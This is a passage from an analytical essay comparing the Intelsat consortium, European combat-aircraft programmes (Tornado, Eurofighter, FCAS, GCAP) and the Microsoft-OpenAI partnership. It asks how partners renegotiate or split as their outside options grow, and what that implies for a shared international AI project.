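
The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which opened in the same year as PanAmSat's first launch, gave telephone companies another way to carry calls. In a 2000 law, Congress threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the American market unless it privatised. The next year the members exchanged their stakes for shares in a new company. The United States, the original leader, had pushed hardest to end the consortium after its own share had fallen and its companies wanted to compete.

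The members kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, to make sure the company kept serving all countries. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general complained that the contract had left ITSO's funding open to negotiation, and that the company had refused to use the agreed formula and paid much less. The members had also let the company use orbital positions that belonged to them jointly. According to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026), they have lost several of these in recent years. In one case, the government responsible for registering the position asked to cancel it four days before an amendment to protect such positions took effect. ITSO is a party to these disputes, but they illustrate the commitment problem that can follow a state's sale of its stake.

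### Why Intelsat lasted 37 years

The bargaining model predicts much of this history. The other members got better terms as their alternatives improved, and the consortium continued while the members could earn more together than apart. But the model doesn't explain why they avoided the costly breakups that ended other joint projects.

Part of the answer may be that each member's ownership share followed its use of the satellites. Suppose Intelsat collects 100 in charges, spends 40 on running the satellites and returns the other 60 to its owners. A member with 10% of the traffic and 10% of the shares pays 10 and gets back 6, so its net cost is 4, a tenth of the running costs. If all charges double, it pays 20 and gets back 16. Its net cost is still 4, so it has no reason to fight over prices. But if its traffic grows to 20% at the original charges while its share stays at 10%, it pays 20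 and gets back 6. Its net cost is then 14 instead of the 8 that its use would justify, and it will demand new terms.

Intelsat recalculated the shares regularly, including when members joined or left, so it could correct such imbalances without renegotiating. Under the operating agreement published by the Macao Government Printing Bureau, a member that did not want to invest more could ask for a smaller share. But the formula did not account for members' growing ability. A country that built its own satellites and moved its traffic to them would have received a smaller share of Intelsat just as its outside option improved. The formula probably prevented many quarrels, but it does not explain why Europe stayed.

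The value of the network better explains why members stayed. With 77 members, Intelsat could connect 2,926 pairs of countries. If 20 members had left to form a separate network, the two networks together could have connected only 1,786 pairs, a loss of 39%. This overstates the damage, because many of the lost links would have carried little traffic. But a European system could not have replaced the links to America and Asia. Members could also keep those links while they built regional satellites, so they did not have to choose between Intelsat and their own industries.

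The end of Intelsat as a consortium fits this explanation. It lost its special position once cables and private satellites could also connect continents, and its members then gave up joint ownership. Members' ownership shares still followed their use of the system, so that rule alone was not enough to hold them together. Pressure from Congress also contributed, and one case is not enough to separate the two causes.

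The slow pace of change also helped. Ariane first flew in December 1979, 11 years after the Symphonie directors had asked for a launch. European strength grew gradually, probably too slowly to meet Powell's condition for a breakdown, and the members had time to renegotiate before anyone could leave with a complete system. The United States did not need to end the partnership early to avoid worse terms later.

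### Limits of the comparison

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses Intelsat as its preferred model for an AI project in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Several conditions that helped Intelsat may be missing from such a project. Intelsat's members could see years in advance that a rival was building a rocket, whereas a hidden advance in AI training methods might change the relative strength of an AI project's members within months.

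Intelsat's purpose was civil, and its agreement let members build military satellites outside the consortium. A member could therefore accept less control over Intelsat without risking its security. AI systems often have both civil and military uses, so governments could not easily separate the two this way.

The United States also had good reasons to want many members. Each new member added a country that the others could call, and a worldwide network served American foreign policy. Most members were national telephone authorities serving different territories, so one member's growth rarely took customers from another. A country that leads in AI might prefer fewer partners if each new one could compete with it or leak the model weights.

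## European combat aircraft: partner exits and disputes over workshare

Unlike a member of Intelsat, a European government that wants its own combat aircraft usually has to leave the joint programme, because few can afford to develop two aircraft. France has split from its partners three times, in 1967, in 1985 and in June 2026, when it and Germany abandoned the fighter they had planned since 2017. Each time, the French company Dassault could design a fighter without foreign help.

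### Early exits

In May 1965 Britain and France agreed to develop two aircraft together. A French firm led the work on the Jaguar, a light attack aircraft. The British Aircraft Corporation was to lead the work on a larger aircraft whose wings could swing back for high speed, with Dassault as its partner. But Dassault was also developing its own swing-wing fighter, the Mirage G, with French government money. France withdrew from the larger project in June 1967, citing its cost, and the Mirage G flew that November. The French air force never bought the Mirage G, so cost may have been a real reason for leaving as well as a convenient one. France stayed in the Jaguar programme, and each country bought about 200 Jaguars.

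In 1968 Britain joined West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada in planning what became the Tornado. Belgium and Canada left before the others set up a joint company, Panavia, in March 1969. The Netherlands left soon afterwards because it wanted a simpler aircraft. None of the three countries that left could have built a comparable aircraft alone, but all could buy one from the United States. Belgium and the Netherlands ordered the F-16 in 1975, and Canada chose the F-18 in 1980. Britain, West Germany and Italy stayed and built almost 1,000 Tornados.

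In 1983 Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began to plan a common fighter for the 1990s. France wanted a lighter aircraft than the others did, with a version that could land on its carriers, and it wanted Dassault to lead the design. In August 1985 Britain, West Germany and Italy went ahead without France, and Spain joined them a few weeks later. Their aircraft became the Eurofighter Typhoon, and France built the Rafale.

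France visibly had an outside option before it left the joint programme. Its government had already paid Dassault to build a demonstrator, an experimental aircraft that proves a design, which flew in July 1986. British firms were also building a demonstrator, which flew a month later, but Britain stayed in the programme. The ability to build a fighter alone was therefore not enough to make a partner leave.

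### Orders, workshare and exit penalties

Workshare is each country's part of the design and production in a joint programme. The Eurofighter partners tied each country's share of production to the number of aircraft it promised to buy. They all cut their orders after the Cold War, and Germany made by far the largest cut.

| | Original plan | After the cuts | From 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 250 (33%) | 232 (40%) | 232 (37%) |
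| Germany | 250 (33%) | 140 (24%) | 180 (29%) |
| Italy | 165 (22%) | 121 (21%) | 121 (20%) |
| Spain | 100 (13%) | 87 (15%) | 87 (14%) |

The rule gives a government reason to promise more orders than it expects to place. West Germany originally planned to buy 600 Tornados but cut this to 324 in 1972. Critics suspected it had exaggerated its needs to bring the joint company's headquarters to Munich and gain more influence over the design.

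Partners cannot easily move work once they have placed it. After Germany cut its Eurofighter order, it was entitled to only 24% of production, but it did not want to give up so much of its original third. German factories already had the designs and tools for the centre of the fuselage, so moving their work elsewhere would have been expensive for everyone. The dispute was settled in January 1996, when Germany agreed to order 40 more aircraft, partly to keep its factories busy. Because each partner's share of the work depended on its orders, this raised Germany's entitlement to 29%.

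Germany came close to leaving the Eurofighter programme in 1992, when its new defence minister, Volker Rühe, announced that it would not buy the aircraft. The Soviet threat had gone, reunification was expensive, and he wanted a lighter and cheaper plane. But a study found that most alternatives would cost more than continuing, and earlier German governments had signed agreements with heavy penalties for leaving. That December, the four partners settled on a cheaper version of the same aircraft.

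An exit penalty works best late in a programme. Suppose a country still has to pay 20 towards development. If it leaves, its partners must cover that 20 themselves, because an aircraft costs nearly as much to design for three air forces as for four. If the agreement requires full compensation, the leaver pays 20 and gets no aircraft, so it gains nothing by leaving. But if it owes only its share of contracts already signed, say 5, it saves 15. That saving shrinks as the partners sign more contracts.

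France left joint aircraft projects in 1967 and 1985, and Belgium, Canada and the Netherlands left between 1968 and 1970, all before the partners had signed the main development contracts. Germany threatened to leave the Eurofighter project four years after the partners committed to developing it, but stayed after obtaining new terms. Money already invested helped to keep partners in these projects, whereas in Chile it exposed the copper companies to new demands. Penalties for leaving may not fully explain why partners stayed, however, because the least committed countries had already left by the time the penalties became large.

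### What collaboration costs and saves

The defence economist Keith Hartley has discussed a rule of thumb under which the cost of developing an aircraft rises with the square root of the number of partner countries. If one country could develop a fighter for 50, two would spend about 71 in total, three would spend 87 and four would spend 100. The extra money pays for committees, duplicated work and design compromises. Each country still saves by sharing, since its share falls from 50 to about 35 with two countries, 29 with three and 25 with four. But the second country saves the first 15, while the third saves each existing member only 6 and the fourth only 4. The rule is too rough to predict the cost of any particular aircraft, but it shows why governments may welcome a second country and hesitate over a third or fourth.

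Longer production runs should also reduce the cost of each aircraft. The Eurofighter partners lost part of that saving by running four final assembly lines, one in each country.

Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011) that Britain was buying 160 Typhoons instead of 232 and that the cost of each had risen by 75%. It criticised slow and inefficient decisions among the four partners. But spreading the same total cost over fewer aircraft would have raised the cost of each by 45%, so collaboration cannot account for the whole increase.

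France built the Rafale on its own, and in 2013 the French Senate put the cost of the programme at about €46 billion for 286 aircraft, or €160 million each including development. Working alone did not make France much quicker. The air force's first Rafale squadron became operational in 2006, at about the same time as the first Typhoon squadrons.

### The Franco-German bargain of 2017 to 2019

President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017. Its centre was a new fighter that would fly with drones and exchange data with them and other forces through a secure network called the combat cloud. *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026) put the cost at €100 billion. Dassault and Airbus, which represented German industry, agreed to develop the fighter together at the Berlin air show in 2018, according to Aviation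 Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*.

In 2019 the companies divided the leading roles and expected a demonstrator to fly in 2026. Dassault would lead on the fighter and Airbus on the drones and the combat cloud, according to UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners*. Each company would lead where it had most to offer, much as GE and Snecma had divided their engine. But the fighter was by far the most valuable part, and Airbus wanted a substantial role in designing it too.

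Spain joined in 2019, and Airbus represented Spanish industry as well. Because each country had an equal share, Dassault's part of the work on the fighter fell from a half to a third, and Airbus had the other two-thirds. If the countries also had equal votes, Airbus could outvote Dassault two to one on an aircraft that Dassault was supposed to lead.

Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, argued that a company cannot be responsible for an aircraft without the authority to decide its design and choose its suppliers. In July 2025 German media reported that France was demanding about 80% of the work on the fighter. Trappier disputed this and said the issue was leadership. Airbus and German industry objected to having less say in decisions, since Germany was paying as much as France.

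The partners also fought over intellectual property. Dassault did not want to give a possible future competitor the methods it had developed over decades, such as those behind its flight controls. Germany wanted enough access to maintain and modify its own aircraft without asking Dassault each time. If Dassault kept its older methods secret, German engineers might be unable to change the joint design.

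In December 2022 the partners agreed on a €3.2 billion contract for about three and a half years of work towards the demonstrator. This was only about 3% of the whole project's estimated cost. The contract allowed work to continue without settling who would control the fighter, and the partners faced that question again when they had to decide whether to build the demonstrator.

### The end of the joint fighter

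In March 2026 the two governments appointed one French and one German mediator, who could not find a solution. Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, abandoned the joint fighter in June. According to Space War's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026), officials in both capitals blamed the companies' inability to agree. Trappier had kept insisting that Dassault could build the fighter alone and had refused to have it "co-managed".

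In July Macron confirmed that joint work on the aircraft and its engine had stopped. Work on the combat cloud and some other elements continues, and Rinke reported that officials wanted this remaining work to keep the FCAS name, which would let Macron avoid declaring the whole project over. The remaining work is still valuable because French and German aircraft will have to exchange data in a war, whoever builds them.

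France is now planning a national fighter, the Avion de Combat du Futur. According to Defense News, General Jérôme Bellanger, head of the French air force, told parliament that it should fly conventional missions in 2040 and carry a new nuclear missile in 2050. France may cooperate with other countries, but only if the aircraft does not depend on them. Bellanger said that the work already done on stealth and on the joint fighter would help the national one.

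Trappier has said that Dassault, the engine maker Safran and the electronics company Thales could develop the aircraft for well under €50 billion. The €100 billion for FCAS also covered drones and the combat cloud, so the difference does not show that cooperation doubled the price. Trappier had good reason to give a low estimate, too, since Dassault would receive much of the money.

Germany is in a weaker position. Its defence minister, Boris Pistorius, does not think German industry can build a fighter alone, although Airbus and seven German companies formed a group called Team Gen 6 in June to work on one. AviationPros' *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026) reports that he wants to choose between two options by the end of March 2027. Germany could join the fighter programme of Britain, Italy and Japan, which should produce an aircraft in 2035, or Airbus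 could lead a new European project, which would take until the early 2040s.

Spain would probably join the European project, and Sweden's Saab might too. *Schweden oder Briten* (Linnemann, 2026) reports that a German defence ministry paper recommended working with Sweden and Spain. Pistorius, however, has often spoken favourably of Britain. Keeping both options open gives Germany some bargaining power, but the delay also has drawbacks. Aviation Week's *Airbus Wants Decision Soon On Future Fighter Plan* reports that Airbus is pressing for an answer.

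### The British, Italian and Japanese alternative

Britain, Italy and Japan began the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and signed a treaty on it a year later. The treaty created an intergovernmental organisation in Reading, England, that manages the programme and places contracts for all three governments. Companies from the three countries own equal thirds of Edgewing, the joint company that designs the aircraft. FCAS never had a single company of this kind. Edgewing gives the partners one place to settle technical disputes, though it does not remove the causes of those disputes.

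None of the three countries has made going alone as central to its position as France did. Japan initially took that course, planning in 2018 for its own industry to lead the work, but it changed its plans partly because of the development cost, according to FACTA's *日仏伊「次期戦闘機開発」に独合流／「35年運用開始」は遅延必至* (2026). Because their alternatives are poorer than France's, the partners have more to gain from staying together.

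Technology and money have nevertheless caused friction. In April 2025 Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, accused Britain of not sharing its technology fully. Britain then took so long to settle its defence budget that its funding arrived on the day the programme's cash was due to run out (Kington, 2026, *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow*). Two days later the partners announced a development contract worth £4.6 billion (Kington, 2026, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet*). The contract has moved the programme closer to the stage at which leaving becomes expensive.

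On 28 November 2026, the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that Japan's government was considering a smaller financial contribution to GCAP, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Μείωση της χρηματοδοτικής συμμετοχής της στο μαχητικό 6ης γενιάς GCAP*. Japan's ministries disagree about the defence budget for the five years from April 2027. The finance ministry has proposed 50 to 60 trillion yen, while the defence ministry and the ruling party had expected 80 trillion, according to Fakti.bg's *Japan Warns of Up to 80% Cut in Weapons Orders*. UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm GCAP participation* reports that the British minister Luke Pollard has said all three countries remain committed. However, he was answering a question about drones, and his statement doesn't rule out a smaller Japanese contribution.

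### Whether to admit Germany

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in October 2026 that he was open to Germany joining GCAP. Germany has the largest defence budget in the European Union and could share the cost and order many aircraft. Italy and Japan were less enthusiastic. The Financial Times reported in November that Crosetto had opposed an equal role for Germany and suggested making it an observer, like Canada, with no part in designing the aircraft. A German official called the offer unacceptable, according to Mediafax's *Italia se opune planurilor Germaniei de a participa la dezvoltarea unui avion*, which relays the report.

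Italy denied opposing German membership in the GCAP fighter program. The Italian government says it supports full membership and has presented observer status as a first step (Kington, 2026, *Italy backs rapid German membership path into GCAP fighter program*). Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*, doubts the denial because Italy and Japan had responded coolly to Burnham.

Under the square-root rule, a fourth partner would reduce each member's development cost from 29 to 25. But if each country's companies receive work in proportion to what the country pays, their work would fall by the same amount. A government that sees the programme mainly as a way to support its aerospace industry may therefore gain little from a new partner, even before it considers delays. FACTA also found fears in Japan that Germany's entry would reduce Japan's influence.

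Observer status would be risky for Germany even if Italy meant it as a first step. While Germany waited, the three members would settle more of the design and sign more contracts, leaving less work for German companies. Germany would be relying on them to admit it later on equal terms, and they might have less reason to do so each year. Japan's budget problems could help Germany, because the members would value German money more if one of them wanted to contribute less.

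Pistorius also has doubts, pointing out that GCAP's members spent years agreeing on their contracts and might have to revise them at length if Germany joined. Germany, too, would find a delay hard to accept, since the early date is one of GCAP's main attractions.

### Why the Franco-German fighter failed

The most obvious explanation for the partnership's failure is that Dassault can build fighters alone. This strength seems to have made France unwilling to accept an equal role, though still willing to cooperate. Dassault has worked well with foreign partners when it was in charge. For example, it led the development of nEUROn, an experimental stealth drone that six European countries paid for and that first flew in 2012. France could build fighters long before 2017, so its outside option need not have grown for the partnership to fail.

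Spain's entry may have mattered because it reduced France's equal share. Suppose a joint fighter is worth 110 to France and Germany together, while France could get 50 alone and Germany 20. Equal shares give each of them 55, so both stay. Spain, which could get 20 alone, then joins and raises the joint value to 130. The project is still worth 40 more than the partners could get separately, but equal shares now give each country only about 43. France leaves unless the shares change, because it could still get 50 alone. Giving France 60 and the others 35 each would have kept all three.

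Differing requirements partly explain why the partners did not agree on such a division, because they reduced what the partners could gain together. France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on a carrier, and Germany needed neither. These differences were clear from the beginning, and the carrier requirement had already divided France from its partners in 1985, so they do not explain the timing by themselves. But Germany ordered American F-35s in 2022, partly to carry American nuclear bombs, and Merz later questioned whether the German air force needed a new manned fighter. The joint aircraft had probably become less valuable to Germany than it was in 2017.

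Pistorius first said that reality had shattered the project (Lange, 2026, *Boris Pistorius bedauert FCAS-Aus*). At a hearing on 9 November 2026, he blamed the companies for failing to agree and said the founders had paid too much attention to the project's "ideological superstructure" and too little to its organisation and contracts. He denied that governments were responsible for the end of the project, although they had approved those arrangements.

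The contracts did leave the main dispute unresolved, and GCAP's members took more care over theirs. But GCAP is only a partial test of his argument, because its members also had worse alternatives and the programme is still young. A bad contract is also an incomplete explanation. The partners had years to improve it, and two mediators tried in 2026, so something else must have kept them from agreeing.

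Control over the design is a likely obstacle because it affects who will be able to build the next aircraft. If German engineers spent twenty years following Dassault's lead, Germany might end up even less able to build a fighter alone. Dassault could promise to share what it knew, but it would have little reason to keep that promise once the aircraft was flying. If it shared its methods early, it might train its strongest future competitor. Money could not easily settle this, since neither side could be sure how the other would use its position later. The companies' demands are consistent with this commitment problem but do not prove that it was decisive.

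The companies' interests also differed from those of the governments paying them. If France built a fighter alone, its taxpayers would pay the full cost, while Dassault would lead the whole design and keep its methods to itself. Dassault therefore had a better outside option than France did. Macron still wanted the joint fighter when Dassault was already arguing for a national one, but he could not build it without Dassault's engineers. Governments funding a shared AI project would have a similar problem if the researchers worked for companies that preferred to build their own models.

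## Microsoft and OpenAI: a partnership renegotiated as one side grew

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was a small research laboratory when Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. By 2026 it had other investors and other suppliers of compute. Unlike France, which left its partners in a fighter aircraft project, OpenAI stayed with Microsoft. The two companies revised their agreement three times between January 2025 and April 2026, and Microsoft gave up some of its exclusive rights each time.

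Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, is its largest supplier of computing power, sells its models and increasingly competes with it. The partnership is not strictly a joint venture, because the companies never set up a separate, jointly owned business.

### How the terms changed

In 2019 OpenAI needed a lot of money for compute and did not want to build products to earn it. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (OpenAI, 2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In return for its investment, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform (Microsoft, 2019).

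In January 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, Microsoft (2023) announced a further investment of several billion dollars and said each company could sell the resulting technology independently. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure would remain the only cloud for all its research and products, and for its API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

The exclusivity began to weaken two years later. Microsoft kept its exclusive hold on the API but accepted a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, so OpenAI could buy it elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it (Microsoft, 2025). In October 2025, Microsoft gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). On 27 April 2026, the two companies published identical summaries of an agreement that ended the remaining exclusivity (Microsoft and OpenAI, 2026).

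| | July 2019 | January 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Azure only | Azure only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | No first refusal; $250 billion more of Azure | Azure is the "primary" cloud |
| Sales | Microsoft is preferred partner | Both may sell; API on Azure only | API on Azure only | API on Azure only until AGI; some other products on any cloud | Any cloud, but Azure first |
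| Microsoft's licence | Some pre-AGI technology | Use in Microsoft's products | Use in Microsoft's products; contract to 2030 | Exclusive until AGI; models and products to 2032 | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Revenue share | Not announced | Not announced | Each pays the other | Continues until AGI | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030 and up to a cap |
| Microsoft's stake | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | About 27% | Remains a major shareholder |
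| Effect of AGI | Outside the planned licence | Not announced | Not announced | A panel must verify it | None on payments or licence |

The terms do not seem to have changed again by the end of October 2026. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a revised partnership in July, but the terms it described match those of April. *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026), published on 29 October, still treated the April agreement as in force.

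### A contract that depended on AGI

Before October 2025, a clause let OpenAI alone decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft feared OpenAI might do so too early. The clause gave OpenAI bargaining power even if it never used it. It also meant Microsoft could lose its rights just when its investment had succeeded.

The October agreement dealt with part of this problem. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. But Microsoft's exclusivity and the revenue share would still end once the panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

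In April 2026 the companies removed the clause. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times, says the clause could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology. The October terms had already removed most of that risk, so in April Microsoft mainly gained more secure payments. An unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

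Suppose OpenAI owes Microsoft 10 at the end of each of the next five years, unless AGI has arrived by then. If Microsoft puts the chance of that at 20% a year, it expects to receive about 27 instead of 50. If OpenAI puts the chance at 5%, it expects to pay about 43. Replacing the conditional payments with a guaranteed total of 35 would make both better off by their own estimates. If they agreed on the chance, removing the AGI clause would mostly move money from OpenAI to Microsoft, and OpenAI would want something in return, such as the freedom to sell on other clouds.

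### What each company could get elsewhere

OpenAI's need for compute outgrew what Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. OpenAI turned to Microsoft's competitors. It planned Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It agreed to use Google's cloud in the summer of 2025 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*).

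Amazon offered the most complete alternative. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* reports that in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon would also distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents. It could provide capital, chips and a route to customers, all of which OpenAI had once obtained from Microsoft. These sums are plans and commitments, not money spent. OpenAI's latest commitment to Azure, $250 billion, was larger than its $138 billion commitment to Amazon.

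OpenAI also had more income of its own. According to leaked documents cited by Ámbito, it paid Microsoft a net $865.8 million in revenue share in the first nine months of 2025. If OpenAI paid 20% of its revenue, as several outlets have reported but neither company has confirmed, its revenue would have been more than $4.3 billion, because the leaked figure is what remained after subtracting Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

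OpenAI's valuation also rose quickly. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about $135 billion in October 2025, which implies a valuation of $500 billion for the whole company. Six months later, the Irish Times reported a valuation of $852 billion. These valuations depend on what a small number of investors will pay, but they help explain why OpenAI no longer needed Microsoft to finance it.

Microsoft developed alternatives as well. The October agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which implies that earlier terms had restricted it. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) describes Microsoft's own models as competition for OpenAI. Microsoft had also invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* lists a gain on that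 investment in Microsoft's results for the quarter to June.

Yet Microsoft was earning more from OpenAI than ever. It took in $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter, and $10 billion in the quarter to September. The September quarter's figure was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and, as *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes, more than Microsoft made from Xbox. That figure is unaudited and combines cloud services with the revenue share, so it does not show how much came from each. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an estimate based on the company's filings.

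### Did Microsoft's bargain obsolesce?

Microsoft's exclusive rights shrank after it had paid most of the money it had committed to OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*, which quotes Microsoft's accounts, the company had committed $13 billion and paid $11.6 billion of it by the end of September 2025. Four weeks later it gave up its right of first refusal, and within seven months it had lost its remaining exclusive rights.

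In this partnership, OpenAI is in the position of the host government. It gained bargaining power because other cloud companies competed to supply it, much as Canada could bargain with established car makers once Japanese and Korean firms had arrived. OpenAI did not have to learn to build a cloud business, whereas Chile gained power partly by learning to run its mines.

The timing also suggests that OpenAI's alternatives affected the terms only once they were good enough. Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud for more than five years, and then the companies revised the arrangement three times in 15 months. This resembles the rule that an outside option affects a bargain only once it is better than what its holder already receives. The evidence is limited because the companies did not publish the full earlier contracts and may have adjusted other terms in private.

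Amazon's offer seems to have forced the last revision. On the day OpenAI announced it, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own terms had not changed. Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which do not remember earlier requests. But an agent on a long task has to remember what it has done, so the rule did not clearly cover the products that OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon. Two months later the companies abandoned the rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that Microsoft feared the Amazon plan would break its contract, and that the two chief executives negotiated the new terms personally.

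But Microsoft did much better than Anaconda or Kennecott. It had bought shares in OpenAI, and their value rose as OpenAI gained bargaining power. At the October valuation, they were worth about ten times what Microsoft had committed. Microsoft also received concessions in April. It kept its licence until 2032 and no longer had to pay OpenAI a share, 20% according to press reports, of what it earned by selling OpenAI's models.

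In 2025, OpenAI had also needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can earn unlimited profits but has a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the change as part of the October agreement, after what Ámbito describes as almost a year of difficult talks. Unlike Chile, which could nationalise the copper mines by amending its constitution, OpenAI could not change Microsoft's rights on its own.

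The end of exclusivity may even have made the partnership more valuable. Suppose letting OpenAI sell on other clouds costs Microsoft 100 in sales, on which it would have earned 30, but brings OpenAI 300 in new sales. If OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of these, Microsoft receives 60 and is better off by 30. The Irish Times' source said the revenue share covers sales on rival clouds. But once the payments reach the cap, Microsoft gets nothing from further sales except through its stake in OpenAI.

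Microsoft's share price fell by about 3% on the day of the April announcement, which suggests investors thought the company had lost on balance. But a single day's movement is weak evidence, especially since investors already knew about OpenAI's deal with Amazon.

### Research methods and model weights

The October agreement gave Microsoft different rights to OpenAI's research than to its finished models. Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models only until 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first. Its rights to the model weights and to the code for running and adjusting the models lasted longer. In April OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was winding down transfers of its most advanced research, except what Microsoft needed to sell its products.

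A company that has a model's weights can sell that model, but knowing the methods used to train it gives the company a better chance of training the next one. OpenAI therefore had good reason to protect its methods once Microsoft was free to build competing models, and in this respect the partnership resembles a learning race.

But the partners' growing independence owed at least as much to new contracts with other companies as to skills they had learned from each other. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology for years without leaving, and the contract may have held back Microsoft's own models as much as any lack of skill did. The October agreement also limited how much compute Microsoft could use if it developed AGI with OpenAI's technology, though the limit was well above what developers then used to train leading models. OpenAI, for its part, could buy compute from Amazon or Google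 without first learning how Azure worked.

Microsoft also continued to use OpenAI's models after it began training its own. A cloud company can offer customers several competing models, so having its own does not make another company's worthless. In learning-race terms, Microsoft could still earn common benefits from selling OpenAI's technology after gaining private benefits from its own research.

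### The value of the retained stake

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019 fits the view that a minority stake is an option to expand. It limited what Microsoft could lose if OpenAI failed, and Microsoft invested far more as the technology improved.

The theory also predicts that strong growth will lead one partner to buy out the other, as Kogut found among American manufacturing ventures. Microsoft's stake instead fell from about 27% after the October restructuring to 24% in September 2026, and Microsoft did not explain why. If it sold no shares, OpenAI's share count must have grown by about an eighth. At the April valuation, buying the other 76% would have cost Microsoft almost $650 billion, and it apparently had no right to force the other owners to sell.

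Microsoft's right of first refusal came closer to a real option, because it allowed Microsoft to supply new capacity without requiring it to. If OpenAI's plans had looked too risky, Microsoft could have declined to build the data centres and left another company to take the risk. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up this right and received a $250 billion order from OpenAI. The order is worth less if OpenAI might be unable to pay, and by September 2026 OpenAI already owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions.

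The retained shares did not give Microsoft a steady return either. In its unaudited quarterly results, Microsoft reported a non-cash loss of $3.1 billion on OpenAI for the quarter to September 2025 and a non-cash gain of $7.6 billion for the next. Still, the shares give Microsoft a reason to want OpenAI to succeed even when OpenAI buys compute from Amazon. If a contract with Amazon made OpenAI worth $100 more, a 24% stake would gain $24, which would offset some of the business that Azure lost.

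### Why the companies did not separate

Both companies still had a lot to lose. OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders in early 2026, or about $281 billion, according to Foley. Microsoft could have offered the data centres meant for OpenAI to other customers, but it probably would have had to lower its prices to fill so many at once. OpenAI could not have moved all its work to other clouds quickly because compute was already scarce. The new agreement made it easier for each company to work with others without having to replace its partner immediately.

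The contract also made it risky for either company to ignore the other's rights. The Financial Times had reported that Microsoft was considering legal action over the Amazon deal. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and would not have wanted a long dispute over who could sell its products. Microsoft also had reasons to avoid court, since a lawsuit could have damaged one of its largest customers and reduced the value of its own stake. Microsoft did not sue, but having the option probably helped it obtain more in April.

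The companies could adjust many terms in their negotiations. They could change how long the licence lasted, make it non-exclusive, cap the revenue share or stop one side's payments. They did not have to decide who would own all of OpenAI or whether Microsoft would lose all access to its models. France and Germany had a harder problem with their fighter, because each wanted influence over the design of the same aircraft.

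OpenAI could also issue shares to new investors without asking Microsoft to leave. Microsoft's percentage fell, but its stake remained valuable, and it could hold the shares or eventually sell some of them. This made it easier for Microsoft to accept that other companies would finance OpenAI's growth and want something in return.

Unequal growth has led Microsoft and OpenAI to renegotiate their terms over several years, but the settlement is too recent to show whether the partnership will last. OpenAI's payments are due to end in 2030 and Microsoft's licence in 2032. By then, Microsoft may have better models of its own and OpenAI may have enough compute elsewhere, which could leave both with little reason to renew the agreement.

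States in a shared AI project could copy some of these terms, for example by giving members licences that expire on different dates or by capping what a growing member owes the others. They might also depend on each other for chips, electricity or researchers as much as Microsoft and OpenAI do now.

Microsoft and OpenAI are American companies that can sue each other. Governments sharing an AI project would find that legal protection much harder to reproduce. If one government already held a copy of the weights, a licence that ended in 2032 would be less reassuring, because no court could make that government stop using them.

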